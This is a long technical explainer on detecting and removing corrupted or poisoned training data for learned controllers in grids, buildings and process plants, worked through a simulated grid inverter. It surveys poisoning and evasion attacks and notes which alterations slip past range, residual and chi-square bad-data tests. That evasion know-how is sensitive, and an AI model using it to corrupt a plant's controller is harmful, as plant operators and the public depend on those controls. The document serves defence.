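# Removing corrupted or manipulated training data from learned controllers in critical infrastructure

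## Learned controllers and how their training data goes bad

A controller is the part of a plant that reads a measurement, such as a temperature, pressure or voltage, and compares it with the value the operator wants. It then moves a valve or switches a transistor to reduce the difference, called the error. Engineers traditionally write the rule for choosing the action by hand, very often as a proportional-integral (PI) loop, whose output is a weighted sum of the present error and the accumulated past error. In a learned controller, the rule is a mathematical function that a fitting procedure adjusts until it reproduces, or improves on, the behaviour in a set of records. Each record, or sample, holds the measurements at one instant and the corresponding control action.

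Learned controllers are most appealing where nobody has good equations for the plant, as in local electricity networks. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that the layouts of these networks change often and measurements are sparse, so the precise network models that older methods need are hard to get. But when a controller learns its rule from records, an error in the records can become an error in the rule. Data cleaning is meant to prevent this by finding suspect samples before training and removing, repairing or down-weighting them. (Security researchers call the removal "sanitization".) How much a bad sample matters depends a good deal on how the controller uses its data.

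### How engineers build them

The simplest way to train a controller is to have a neural network (a function with many adjustable weights) imitate a working controller or a slow but accurate computation. The network learns from examples to give the same action for the same measurements. Tatkare, Topcu and Johnson (2026) did this in *Learning Higher Order DC-DC Converter Control from Inversion* for circuits that convert one DC voltage to another. They prescribed how the circuit should behave, solved its equations backwards for the switching commands that would produce that behaviour, and trained a small network on the resulting trajectories. A false measurement in such training data pairs a sensible action with the wrong situation.

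Other designers first fit a model of the plant and then develop the controller on that model. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) does this for heating and cooling in buildings, using the fitted model to generate extra practice data because experiments on a real building are slow and expensive. A fitted model can be wrong even when every record is correct. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the chilled-water valves of hotels whose first version predicted each unit's response by looking up the seven most similar moments in the building's log. For some units, the lookup linked open valves with hot rooms. The old controller had opened the valves because the rooms were hot, so the predictions reversed cause and effect. No cleaning method would have found a bad sample, because the log itself was correct.

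Direct data-driven control dispenses with the model. A prominent version, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), keeps the recorded trajectories and recombines them. For a linear plant, a theorem known as Willems' fundamental lemma guarantees that every short trajectory is a weighted sum of recorded ones, provided that the recorded inputs varied enough. At each step the controller therefore looks for a list of weights g that satisfies

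[U_p; Y_p; U_f; Y_f] · g = [u_p; y_p; u_f; y_f]

The capital letters stand for stacked windows of recorded inputs U and outputs Y. On the right, u_p and y_p are the most recent live inputs and outputs, and u_f and y_f are the future ones. The controller chooses the future inputs and outputs that best meet its objective within the plant's limits, applies the first part and starts again. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) recounts that, with clean data, this gives the same actions as predictive control with a known model. But the method has no separate fitting step to average out errors in bad data, and because the windows overlap, one altered reading can appear in many columns of the matrix.

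Reinforcement learning learns from a score, called the reward, rather than from examples of correct actions. When it learns from logs, each training record is a transition, which consists of the state of the plant, the action, the reward and the next state. The second version of the hotel system learns this way. At 2 a.m. each night, it runs up to 10,000 updates on the day's transitions and older ones, with a penalty that keeps the new rule close to the one already installed. One false temperature corrupts two transitions, because it appears in the next state of one and the starting state of the following one, and it also makes the reward that depends on it wrong.

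### Where they run today

Most learned controllers are never used outside a simulator. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an older review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies on buildings had reached a real building. Still, some uses are documented, and at least one controller directly runs an industrial process. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company's own initial results show 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less power. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, so any corrupted plant data could have reached them only through the simulator.

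Cooling is the other good example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments with the building-management provider Trane Technologies on a mixed-use commercial building and a university chiller plant, with savings of 13% and 9%. The agent trained offline, recommended set points to the existing controllers, and handed control back when it had no safe action. These were field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source to confirm it. The hotel system runs on 104 units in "shadow" mode, which means it computes and logs valve positions but nothing executes them.

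In power grids, machine learning has been used more often to advise than to control. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from practice, including decision trees that assess whether the European transmission system is operating securely.

The research literature contains no case of someone poisoning the training data of a controller in a working plant, only attacks that researchers staged themselves, mostly in simulation. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, tells operators to protect their data against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning" without citing an incident. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because incident registers may hold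 cases that researchers do not cite, and operators cannot report attacks they never noticed. Zhang and colleagues cite real break-ins in Ukraine and Iran, but those did not involve poisoned training data.

### The running example: an inverter on the grid

*On the Explainability of Black Box Data-Driven Controllers for Power Electronic Converters* (Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg, 2021) provides an example of a small controller trained by imitation. It controls a three-phase inverter, which turns direct current from a source such as a solar array into alternating current for the grid. The inverter is simulated, with a 600 V direct-current supply and a 400 V, 60 Hz grid.

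Three alternating voltages and three alternating currents are awkward to control because they oscillate sixty times a second even in steady operation. Engineers therefore describe them in a frame that rotates in step with the grid voltage, where steady alternating quantities become constants and two numbers replace each set of three. The d ("direct") component lies along the grid voltage, and the q ("quadrature") component lies at right angles to it. The d current carries active power, which does useful work. The q current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth and helps support the voltage.

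The controller has six inputs: the grid voltages v_d and v_q, the currents i_d and i_q, and the two reference values that the operator wants those currents to follow. Its two outputs are the modulation indices m_d and m_q, which set how much of the available direct voltage the inverter's switches reproduce on each axis. The original PI-based controller computes the first as

m_d = (2 / V_dc) · (v_di − ω·L·i_q + v_d)

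where V_dc is the direct voltage, ω the grid's angular frequency, L the inductance of the output filter and v_di the control voltage for the d axis. The last two terms cancel the effects of the q current and of the grid voltage. What remains is L · di_d/dt = −R·i_d + v_di, with R the filter's resistance, so that v_di alone steers the current. The formula for m_q has the same shape.

To copy this controller, Sahoo and colleagues recorded seven seconds of its operation at 100,000 samples a second, or 700,001 samples in total. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 70% of the samples and used the rest for validation and testing. The network cannot match the controller exactly in every situation, because its six inputs do not include the accumulated error that a PI loop relies on, but it fits very closely in ordinary operation.

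The study gives voltages in per unit (p.u.), which means divided by their nominal value, so 1 p.u. is normal. A voltage sag is a brief drop below normal, caused for instance by a short circuit elsewhere on the grid. In a 50% sag, v_d falls to 0.5 p.u.

### Four histories behind a strange sample

When a value of v_d in the training set does not fit its neighbours, the most ordinary explanation is a fault in a sensor or in the logging. For example, a connection drops out for a few milliseconds and the logger writes zero. (Ali and colleagues guard against this in their temperature forecaster by filling a missing target with the last forecast, "never zero".) If the sensor itself fails, the PI controller also acts on the false voltage, so the sample still shows correctly how that controller responds to such a reading. This does little harm to an imitator, but anyone who fits a model of the plant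 now has a voltage that never existed. If only the logger fails, the recorded action was a response to the true voltage, and the imitator learns a wrong pairing.

Random corruption has no aim or pattern. Sahoo and colleagues took 5,000 of their v_d values at random, about 0.7% of the set, and shifted them up or down by as much as 0.05 (in per unit, judging by their plots). Although they attribute the changes to an adversary, the experiment is better read as a test of random corruption because the changes aren't designed to produce a particular effect. They were enough to unbalance the inverter's three phases, but they barely altered the network's fit to the data.

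In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the data, choosing changes for their effect on the finished controller. The attacker may interfere while the plant is recording or edit the stored file afterwards. Unlike a dropped reading, a competent alteration leaves no gap in the file. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), by its own account the first analysis of such attacks on data-driven control, uses gradients to calculate how a small change to each data point would affect the resulting controller, then moves the data in the direction that does the most harm. Very small changes could significantly degrade control. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a method for constructing alterations that guarantees the plant will be unstable once the operator installs the controller.

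Sometimes an unusual value is correct. When a short circuit some distance away pulls v_d down to 0.5 p.u. for a fraction of a second, the PI controller lowers m_d to match. This rare operating condition moves v_d ten times as far as the largest alteration in the experiment above, so judged by size alone it looks far worse than the corruption. The network has to learn from such samples how to respond to a deep sag. Deleting one is a false removal, and it can leave the controller with no usable response to the next sag. Plants rarely have many of these samples, and CISA lists the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the data problems of industrial sites.

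### Poisoned records and attacks on a running controller

All four histories concern data that exists before training. An attacker can also leave the training set alone and attack the controller while it is running. Zhang and colleagues formulate both attacks as optimisation problems. In poisoning, the attacker chooses contaminated samples D_p to maximise a loss L(D_test, θ*), where θ* are the weights that training produces from the genuine data and D_p together. In evasion, the weights are already fixed, and the attacker looks for the smallest disturbance r to a live input x₀ that changes the output, so that f(x₀ + r) ≠ f(x₀).

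For the inverter, evasion would mean feeding a falsified v_d reading to a network trained on clean data. The network would respond reasonably to a false number, so cleaning the training data beforehand would not help. An attacker can also do damage without falsifying anything. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked prize-winning grid-control agents in simulation by disconnecting power lines, and cut their performance by more than 90%. On a test grid with 118 connection points, one agent kept the network running for an average of 738 steps without attacks, but only 55 when lines were disconnected at random. The remedy was to train the agent further with the attacker present, rather than to remove training samples.

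Defences tend to protect against either altered training data or false live measurements, but not both. Shinohara and colleagues, for example, let the attacker alter stored records freely but assume that live measurements are clean. That assumption is harder to maintain when a controller keeps learning in service. The hotel system trains each night on that day's readings, so a false reading that does little harm at noon can still affect the rule it uses the next morning.

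### What "trustworthy" can mean

Low prediction error on recorded data is a poor reason to trust a controller, as the unbalanced inverter suggests. A better reason is good closed-loop performance, meaning that the plant behaves well when the controller runs it. At a minimum, the plant should be stable, so that after a disturbance it settles instead of oscillating or running away. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build stability into the training in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. Their network imitates an optimal controller for a small grid under constraints from Lyapunov theory, which proves stability by finding a quantity, much like energy, that keeps shrinking. The proof covers their model of the plant, so it may not hold if the real plant behaves differently.

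The owner of a trustworthy controller should also be able to say which conditions the training data covered and what happens outside them. In the hotel system, a fixed, non-learned layer keeps each valve from moving more than 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, whatever the network outputs. Yokogawa tied its agents into the safety functions of the plant's existing control system, and CISA wants AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. According to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, however, most learning-based methods for voltage regulation have no explicit safety mechanism during training.

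Finally, an engineer should be able to check the controller's behaviour against physics. For the inverter, if the currents, their references and v_di are held fixed, the formula above means that m_d must rise by 2/V_dc for every extra volt of v_d, which is 1/300 with a 600 V supply. A trained network whose m_d stays flat as v_d falls has learned behaviour that contradicts the physics of the circuit, even if it fits its records well.

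## Range limits and physical-consistency checks

An engineer can clean training data without training a model by writing rules for what a plausible record looks like and discarding records that break them. Such rules are old, quick to run and easy to read. QARTOD, a quality-control standard for ocean sensors, requires a range check on every dissolved-oxygen reading and strongly recommends checks for spikes, fast changes and flat lines. Plant operators use much the same checks.

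### Fixed limits

A fixed limit checks each value on its own and flags it if it lies outside an allowed interval. The interval may be wide, covering everything the sensor could physically report, or narrow, covering only normal operation. Wide limits catch gross logging errors. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) applies such a limit before every other test to catch missing and impossible values.

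Narrow limits are riskier. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) uses a common band for grid voltage, 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., taken from IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting small generators to the grid. Suppose an engineer keeps only the samples in the inverter's training set whose v_d lies inside this band. Sahoo and colleagues altered v_d by at most 0.05, so every altered sample that started at 1 p.u. passes the filter. But the filter deletes every sample from a 50% sag, as well as those from the 20% sag, where v_d is about 0.8.

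The filter has then removed all of the sags and none of the corruption. The engineer may not notice, because the list of deletions is long. At 100,000 samples a second, a sag lasting a tenth of a second fills 10,000 records, twice the number of altered ones. Widening the band to 0.4 p.u. would keep the sags but also the altered records. No band can remove the altered records and keep the sags, because the altered values of v_d lie closer to normal than those in the genuine sags.

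Rules that combine two measurements separate bad records from good ones better than limits on a single measurement. In *Three-Stage Composite Outlier Identification of Wind Power Data*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first discard wind-turbine records with negative wind speed, negative power, zero power above the cut-in speed (the wind speed at which the turbine starts to generate), or positive power below it. Many bad records remain, especially in dense clusters close to the normal data, and the rules can also remove correct ones. For example, a turbine stopped for maintenance produces no power even in a strong wind, so a reading of zero is correct. Such records are unhelpful when modelling normal output but useful for training a controller that has to handle stoppages.

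Sometimes a fixed limit deliberately removes genuine operating conditions. *Analytics for the Optimization of the Soybean Oil Purification Process* (2026) describes 43,200 rows of plant data, covering five days, from a process that should leave less than 2% oil in its sediment. It recommends deleting every row above 3%, on the grounds that those process conditions are not interesting. A controller trained on the remaining rows would have no examples of the state it most needs to correct.

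### Limits on change

A rate-of-change limit compares each value with the one before it and flags a jump larger than the plant can make. Klymenko states that if the process cannot move by more than ρ per sample, a change of size a over m samples can be genuine only if |a| ≤ m·ρ.

This check works much better on the inverter's scattered alterations, at least in steady operation, because an altered v_d jumps away from its neighbour and back within two samples. If the sizes of the alterations are spread evenly from 0 to 0.05 p.u., a limit of 0.01 p.u. per sample catches about four fifths of them. It also flags the good sample after each one it catches, because the return to normal is also a jump.

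If the filter compares each value with the last recorded one, a sag that begins and ends abruptly exceeds the limit only at its two edges, and the filter keeps the samples in between. A filter that uses the last accepted value instead rejects every sample of the sag, because v_d stays far from that value until the sag is over.

A spike test compares each value with the median of its recent neighbours. Klymenko uses the last 11 samples and flags a value that lies more than 4.5 times the channel's noise level from their median. The threshold is higher on channels with many natural outliers. One bad value hardly moves the median. A sag makes up most of the window by its sixth sample and shifts the median to its own level, so the test flags only the first five samples.

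Slow changes pass all of these tests, because an attacker or an ageing sensor can move v_d a long way in steps that each look plausible. Tightening the limits does not solve this. Klymenko proves that a step in the process and an equal step in the sensor's bias produce statistically identical readings, unless the step is faster than the process could manage. The same holds for a slow drift, so evidence has to come from somewhere other than the suspect measurement. In tests on simulated signals, Klymenko's detectors attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor when they had one channel. With a second channel that measured the rate of change, they got 198 of 213 right.

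### Stuck values

A frozen sensor or a stalled logger repeats its last value, so the stuck-value test flags runs of identical readings that last too long. Klymenko's limit is six in a row. A related check for replayed data flags four consecutive values if each exactly matches one of the previous 256.

Both tests rely on measurement noise, which makes exact repeats unlikely in a healthy signal. They miss a frozen value with a little added noise, and they fail badly on instruments with coarse resolution, whose healthy readings may not change for hours. Klymenko therefore switches off the exact-value checks for any channel in which more than 20% of successive differences are zero or more than 5% of values repeat an earlier one. A noise-free simulation could have the same problem, because a steady v_d would then repeat exactly even in healthy data.

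### Statistical limits

If nobody knows what the limits should be, they can be estimated from the data. The usual method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a whole column of values and flags everything outside μ ± 3σ. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this assumes the values follow a normal distribution, and plant data often don't.

In the inverter example, assume first that every v_d in the set is 1 p.u. apart from the 5,000 alterations, again spread evenly up to 0.05 p.u. in either direction. The standard deviation is then about 0.0024, and the three-sigma rule catches roughly 85% of the alterations. Adding a single 50% sag lasting a tenth of a second raises the standard deviation to about 0.06 and moves the limits out to about 0.81 and 1.17 p.u. The rule then passes every alteration to samples at 1 p.u. and removes the whole sag.

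If other variation is small, the rule deletes a rare sag whether it is shallow or deep. In a column with two levels, the rarer level lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, where p is its share of the samples. That distance exceeds 3 whenever p is below 10%.

Percentile limits have a related defect because they remove the same share of a variable's samples whether the data are perfect or full of errors. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) uses records from four cement plants and keeps values between the 0.01 and 99.99 percentiles. On the inverter's v_d alone, these limits would remove only about 140 of 700,001 samples. But one of the cement plants records 127 parameters, and applying the limits to each separately could remove up to 2.5% of its rows.

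Quartile limits are harder to distort. They flag values below Q1 − k·(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + k·(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 bound the middle half of the data and k is a constant. A short sag hardly moves the quartiles, so the limits stay tight enough to flag both the alterations and the sag itself.

### A trial on real meter data

Liang (2026), in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, applied range, spike, zero-run and stuck-value checks to training data and measured the effect. The model forecasts next-day electricity demand in twelve US buildings and does not control anything, but the cleaning problem is the same. Liang planted missing values, negative values and spikes in the 2016 readings, along with eight-hour blocks of zeros, one frozen value or readings 100 times too large.

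Corrupting 108 of 105,408 training rows raised the error of a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) by 86%, from 0.760 to 1.415, on a scale where repeating last week's readings scores about 1. Liang repaired readings where possible, filling gaps of up to three hours with the last valid value and longer gaps of up to 48 hours with the median for that weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks. After cleaning, the error fell to 0.729. This is lower than the error before corruption, probably because the checks also removed or repaired about 9,100 rows of natural anomalies.

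The first attempt used the same fixed stuck-value and zero-run limits for every building and removed 22,033 rows, of which 22,014 were natural readings and 19 were planted faults. The stuck-value test removed 97.9% of the training year for one meter with coarse resolution, and the zero-run test removed hours when buildings really were idle at night. The resulting forecasts were 25% worse than those of a model trained on the corrupted data.

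Liang then set the stuck-value limit separately for each building, just above the longest constant runs that normally occur there. This stopped the check from flagging healthy meters, but three of them got limits of 62, 73 and 1,371 hours. An eight-hour freeze on those meters now passes, so 16 of the 108 corrupted rows reached the model unrepaired. In a harsher test with 1,660 corrupted rows, the checks found every missing, negative and hundredfold reading, 98% of the zero blocks and 93% of the spikes, but only 68% of the frozen stretches.

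These results are encouraging for ordinary faults but provide little evidence about poisoning. A reading 100 times too large is easy to spot, while an attacker may try to disguise the changes. Liang also calibrated the limits on the clean copy of the data, which an operator with a suspect archive doesn't have. He designed the second version after seeing the first one fail on the same buildings.

### Checking the inverter against its control law

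The inverter's records contain better evidence than the size of v_d. The PI controller computed each m_d from the measurements beside it, so the two must agree. The residual measures by how much they disagree:

r = m_d − (2 / V_dc) · (v_di − ω·L·i_q + v_d)

Here m_d is the recorded value, and everything on the right comes from recorded measurements and known constants. (Other filters use the trained network's own prediction instead of a physical formula.) The one missing quantity is v_di, which is not among the network's six inputs. An engineer can recompute it from the current error e, the difference between the reference and the measured i_d, with the controller gains that Sahoo and colleagues list:

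v_di = 0.3 · e + 20 · ∫ e dt

Because of the integral, the records must be in time order and go back to a moment when the accumulated error is known. This check does not work on a shuffled training file.

A 400 V grid has 400 V between its phases, so the peak voltage of each phase is 400 · √2 / √3, or about 327 V. If the alterations are per unit of this peak, an alteration of 0.05 p.u. is about 16.3 V. Multiplying by 2/600 gives a shift in the residual of about 0.054.

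In a real 50% sag, v_d falls by about 163 V. The controller lowers m_d by about 0.54 in response, so the two changes cancel in the formula and the residual stays near zero. Checking the residual instead of the size of the change therefore exposes the alteration and treats the sag as normal.

The check does not catch everything that is false. If the voltage sensor itself fails, the recorded m_d agrees perfectly with the false reading. That matters little for imitation, but someone who fits a model of the plant needs a different residual, taken from the equation for the filter current:

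L · di_d/dt = −R·i_d + ω·L·i_q + (V_dc / 2)·m_d − v_d

With a 2 mH inductor, a voltage error of 16.3 V makes the two sides differ by only 0.08 A over one 10-microsecond sample. The ordinary ripple from the inverter's switching probably hides that. A fault that lasts for many samples would be easier to find, because the discrepancy accumulates.

### Noise and wrong models

Residuals are never exactly zero, even on genuine data, and alterations smaller than this remaining spread, called the noise floor, cannot be detected. If the logger stores the same numbers the controller used, sensor noise appears in both m_d and v_d and cancels, leaving mostly rounding error. The noise does not cancel if the logger has its own voltage sensor. For example, if that sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 1% of nominal voltage, the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.011, and a three-sigma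 threshold misses most alterations below 0.03 p.u. About 60% of all alterations are below that size if alteration sizes are spread evenly.

Timing errors can be worse than noise. If the file pairs each m_d with a v_d recorded one sample later, the residual is unaffected in steady operation but jumps by as much as 0.54 at the edge of an abrupt sag. The check then deletes the first sample of the sag, which it should keep. One remedy is to flag data only after several large residuals in a row. *Sensor-Level Anomaly Detection in DC–DC Buck Converters with a Physics-Informed LSTM* (2025) sets a threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations and requires three consecutive samples above it. For the inverter, that rule would keep the edge of the sag but miss nearly all the alterations, because 5,000 samples scattered at random among 700,001 rarely occur three in a row.

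The formula must also match the real controller, including any limits on its output. Some controllers divide by the measured direct voltage instead of a fixed 600 V. If the supply is 5% high, a filter that uses 600 V gives every genuine sample at normal voltage a residual of about 0.05, as much as the largest alteration. With the published parameters, the formula gives an m_d of about 1.09 at nominal voltage, but a simple modulator cannot go above 1. If the inverter clips m_d there, the engineer has to include the clipping in the formula or accept a residual of 0.09 in normal operation.

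Where physics is right, it helps. The buck-converter study just mentioned concerns live detection, not cleaning, but it compared a neural-network detector with and without the circuit equations in its training. The equations cut false alarms from 12.4% to 5.8%. (Elsewhere the same paper gives false-alarm rates of 1.2% or less, so the comparison is more informative than the level.)

Other equipment needs different equations, which Haider and colleagues derive from datasheets and grid codes. A solar inverter cannot deliver more power than the sunlight provides, and should deliver about none at night. For a car charger, power must equal voltage times current and must not exceed the available charging capacity. Haider and colleagues use these constraints to repair a poisoned network after training, but the same constraints can screen samples before training.

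One simulated attack on a charger's controller shows why a single constraint is rarely enough. The attack leaves the charger's measurements alone and replaces the correct action with full voltage, full current and full power, where 1 represents the maximum of each. Since 1 = 1 × 1, every poisoned sample satisfies P = V·I. Only the capacity limit exposes these samples, and only when less than full power is available. Likewise, a limit based on available sunlight would catch a false instruction to a solar inverter to deliver full power at midnight, but not in full sun.

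In process plants, engineers check measured flows and energy against balance equations, which require that whatever enters a vessel either leaves it or accumulates there. This practice is known as data reconciliation and gross error detection. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) describes it and reaches the same conclusion as Klymenko's proof, that correcting a measurement requires evidence from outside its own channel.

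### The bad-data test in power grids

Grid operators have the most developed version of this idea. They never measure the complete state of the network directly. Instead, they estimate it from more measurements than they strictly need, and the surplus lets them test whether the measurements agree. In its linear form, the model is

z = H·x + e

where z lists the m measurements, x holds the n unknown voltages and angles, H converts a state into the measurements it should produce, and e is the error. The estimator chooses the state that minimises the weighted sum of squared residuals,

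J = Σ (z_i − H_i·x)² / σ_i²

where H_i is the i-th row of H and σ_i is the expected error of meter i, so that accurate meters count for more. If the errors are normally distributed and the model is correct, J at the best estimate follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) sets out the resulting test: choose an acceptable false-alarm probability α and flag the measurements if J exceeds the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability α.

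For example, three meters might measure the same voltage, each with a standard error of 0.01 p.u., and read 1.00, 1.01 and 1.06 p.u. The best estimate is their average, 1.023. The residuals are about −0.023, −0.013 and +0.037, which gives J ≈ 20.7. With three measurements and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 9.2. J exceeds this threshold, so the readings fail the test.

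J doesn't identify the bad meter, so operators divide each residual by its own standard deviation, here 0.0082, which gives −2.9, −1.6 and +4.5. *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source package for grid analysis, implements the largest normalized residual test, which removes the measurement with the largest value if that value exceeds a threshold. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) sets that threshold by the three-sigma rule. The test therefore removes the third meter's measurement, and an estimate from the other two gives J = 0.5, well within bounds.

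Control rooms use this test on live measurements, but an engineer can also run it on every instant in a training archive. It is very good at finding careless changes. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) found that, on two simulated grids, the test flagged every row that had been altered without regard to the physics of power flow, including rows with only random noise added. The test misses errors that are consistent with the model, however large they are. For example, adding 0.05 to the readings of all three meters above would leave every residual unchanged.

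The test also depends on an accurate physical model. H depends on which lines are in service, their electrical parameters and where the meters are, so checking an archive that spans several years requires the network layout at the time of each record. A genuine record from before a line was rebuilt may look corrupted if it is checked against today's layout. Engineers sometimes allow for an imperfect model by assuming larger measurement errors. *Transformer is All You Need* (2026) describes a detector for inverter-rich grids that multiplies each σ_i by a "desensitization factor" k. This causes fewer genuine records to fail, but it also lets more bad ones pass. With k = 2, J in the three-meter example falls from 20.7 to 5.2, and the bad reading of 1.06 passes.

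## Finding bad samples from a controller's response curves

The checks above need a formula for how the records should fit together. Another approach is to train the controller first, plot how its output responds to each input, and look for records that do not fit the plot. Sahoo and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as the first method for explaining power converter controllers that are "black boxes", meaning nobody can read their rules off their weights. The plots are good at showing engineers which conditions a controller never learned to handle, but much worse at identifying individual bad samples.

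### A good fit and a bad controller

The method grew out of the experiment with the 5,000 altered voltages. Sahoo and colleagues trained one network on the original records and a second of the same kind on the altered ones. Both had a fit score of about 0.9999. This score is apparently the correlation between a network's outputs and the recorded actions, where 1 is a perfect match. The first network kept the inverter's phase voltages balanced, but the second did not, and a 50% sag at 0.2 seconds made its imbalance worse.

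The score could hardly have revealed the problem. Suppose a network copies the control law perfectly and a tenth of the records in the training set come from 50% sags. The correct m_d is about 0.54 lower in a sag, so the genuine values of m_d have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The altered voltages cause errors of up to 0.054, but more than 99% of the records have no error, so the root-mean-square error over the whole set is only 0.003 and the correlation is still 0.9999.

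The cause of the phase imbalance is less clear. Constant m_d and m_q always give three equal phases, so a network whose m_d is slightly too high raises all three together. Unequal phases require m_d and m_q to ripple at twice the grid frequency. It is also surprising that the alterations changed the network much. If the records include even one 50% sag lasting a tenth of a second, 5,000 random shifts of this size reduce the slope of the best-fit line through m_d and v_d by less than 0.2%.

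The second network may also have received altered voltages while it was running, which would make the experiment partly an evasion attack. The description is unclear on this point. The two networks may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the data, since training normally starts from random weights and two runs on identical records give different results. Training several networks on each data set would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but Sahoo and colleagues report only one network per data set.

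### How the curves work

To draw the response curve for v_d, an engineer picks a value such as 0.8 p.u. and writes it into every record in place of the recorded voltage. The other five inputs keep their recorded values. The engineer runs the network on all the modified records, averages the outputs and repeats the procedure for other voltages. The height of the curve at each voltage is

ĥ(v_d) = (1/n) · Σ h(v_d, x_j)

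where h is the network, x_j holds the other five inputs of record j, and n is the number of records. Sahoo and colleagues draw this average as a red line, with a grey line behind it for each separate record.

They call the result "conditional entropy", but it has nothing to do with entropy. In information theory, the conditional entropy of Y given X is Shannon's measure of how uncertain Y remains once X is known:

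H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) · log p(y|x)

It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and it is zero when X fully determines Y. The red line shows ordinary modulation indices, which involve no logarithm and do not measure uncertainty.

The calculation is much older. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined the same average and called it partial dependence. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, added the grey lines and called them individual conditional expectation curves. The preprint of the inverter study cites neither work, so a reader who looks up its method under "conditional entropy" will miss the literature on the method's weaknesses.

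The name is not the only source of confusion, because Sahoo and colleagues first define the curve by a different average:

ĥ(x_i) = ∫ h(x_i, x_j) · P(x_j | x_i) dx_j

Here x_i is the input on the horizontal axis, x_j stands for the other inputs, and P(x_j | x_i) is how likely their values are at a given x_i. At 0.5 p.u., this average uses only the conditions that occur during sags, whereas the sum above uses the conditions of every record. Friedman discusses both and warns that the conditional version mixes an input's effect with the effects of everything that tends to change with it.

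On the inverter, for instance, the operator might request 20 A of q current during sags and none at other times. The control law contains the term −ω·L·i_q, so this current lowers m_d by another 0.05. The conditional average includes this drop in the effect of voltage, so it shows m_d falling by 0.59 in a 50% sag. The plain average gives the correct drop of 0.54 if the network follows the control law. Sahoo and colleagues describe the red line as an average of all the data points, so they probably plotted the plain average.

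An engineer also knows what the v_d curve should look like, because the control law is a sum of separate terms. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, show that for such a sum, the curve for an input equals that input's own term plus a constant. For v_d, this is a straight line, with m_d rising by about 1.09 per p.u. of voltage.

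The average can still be misleading when inputs interact. Goldstein and colleagues generated data in which raising one input by 1 lowered the output by 5 in half the cases and raised it by 5 in the other half. The average curve was nearly flat, as if the input had no effect, but the individual curves showed both trends. A network that imitates an inverter could show a milder version of this if m_d reaches its upper limit in some records, because the curves for those records level off while the others keep rising.

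### A controller that never saw a sag

Sahoo and colleagues first used the curves to look for missing data, which is the method's most convincing use. They prepared three training sets, with no sags, a 20% sag and a 50% sag. The network trained without sags, only at 1 p.u., had a flat response, so m_d stayed the same even when v_d dropped to 0.5 p.u. The network trained with the 20% sag lowered m_d as the control law requires, but they could be confident of this only down to about 0.8 p.u. Training with the 50% sag extended the response to 0.5 p.u.

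A flat response would be dangerous in service. If the grid voltage halves and m_d does not change, the inverter's output exceeds the grid voltage by about 163 V, with only the filter between them. With the published filter values, the current rises by roughly 70 A in the first millisecond. The network still receives the measured currents, so Sahoo and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the system then runs in open loop (without feedback). But the currents would not help much at first, because in the original controller a current error of 70 A produces an immediate correction of only 21 V.

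The fit score would not have revealed this network's problem, because the test samples came from the same sag-free records. The response curve shows the problem before the controller is installed, and the engineer can draw the curve without a recording of a sag.

However, a gap in the data does not always produce a flat line. Goldstein and colleagues point out that each individual curve contains only one observed point, where the input has its recorded value, and the rest is extrapolation. They fitted a model to artificial data with one region left empty, and the curves kept rising through that region as if the data continued. In another example, a neural network predicted the quality of white wines from their chemistry. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted quality began to rise at high pH, where the data contained no such wines.

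A network trained without sags could likewise produce a sensible-looking slope down to 0.5 p.u. by luck. Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark the observed point on each curve with a dot, so that a gap in the data appears as a stretch without dots. Sahoo and colleagues similarly label the empty range on one of their plots.

### Weights for the inputs

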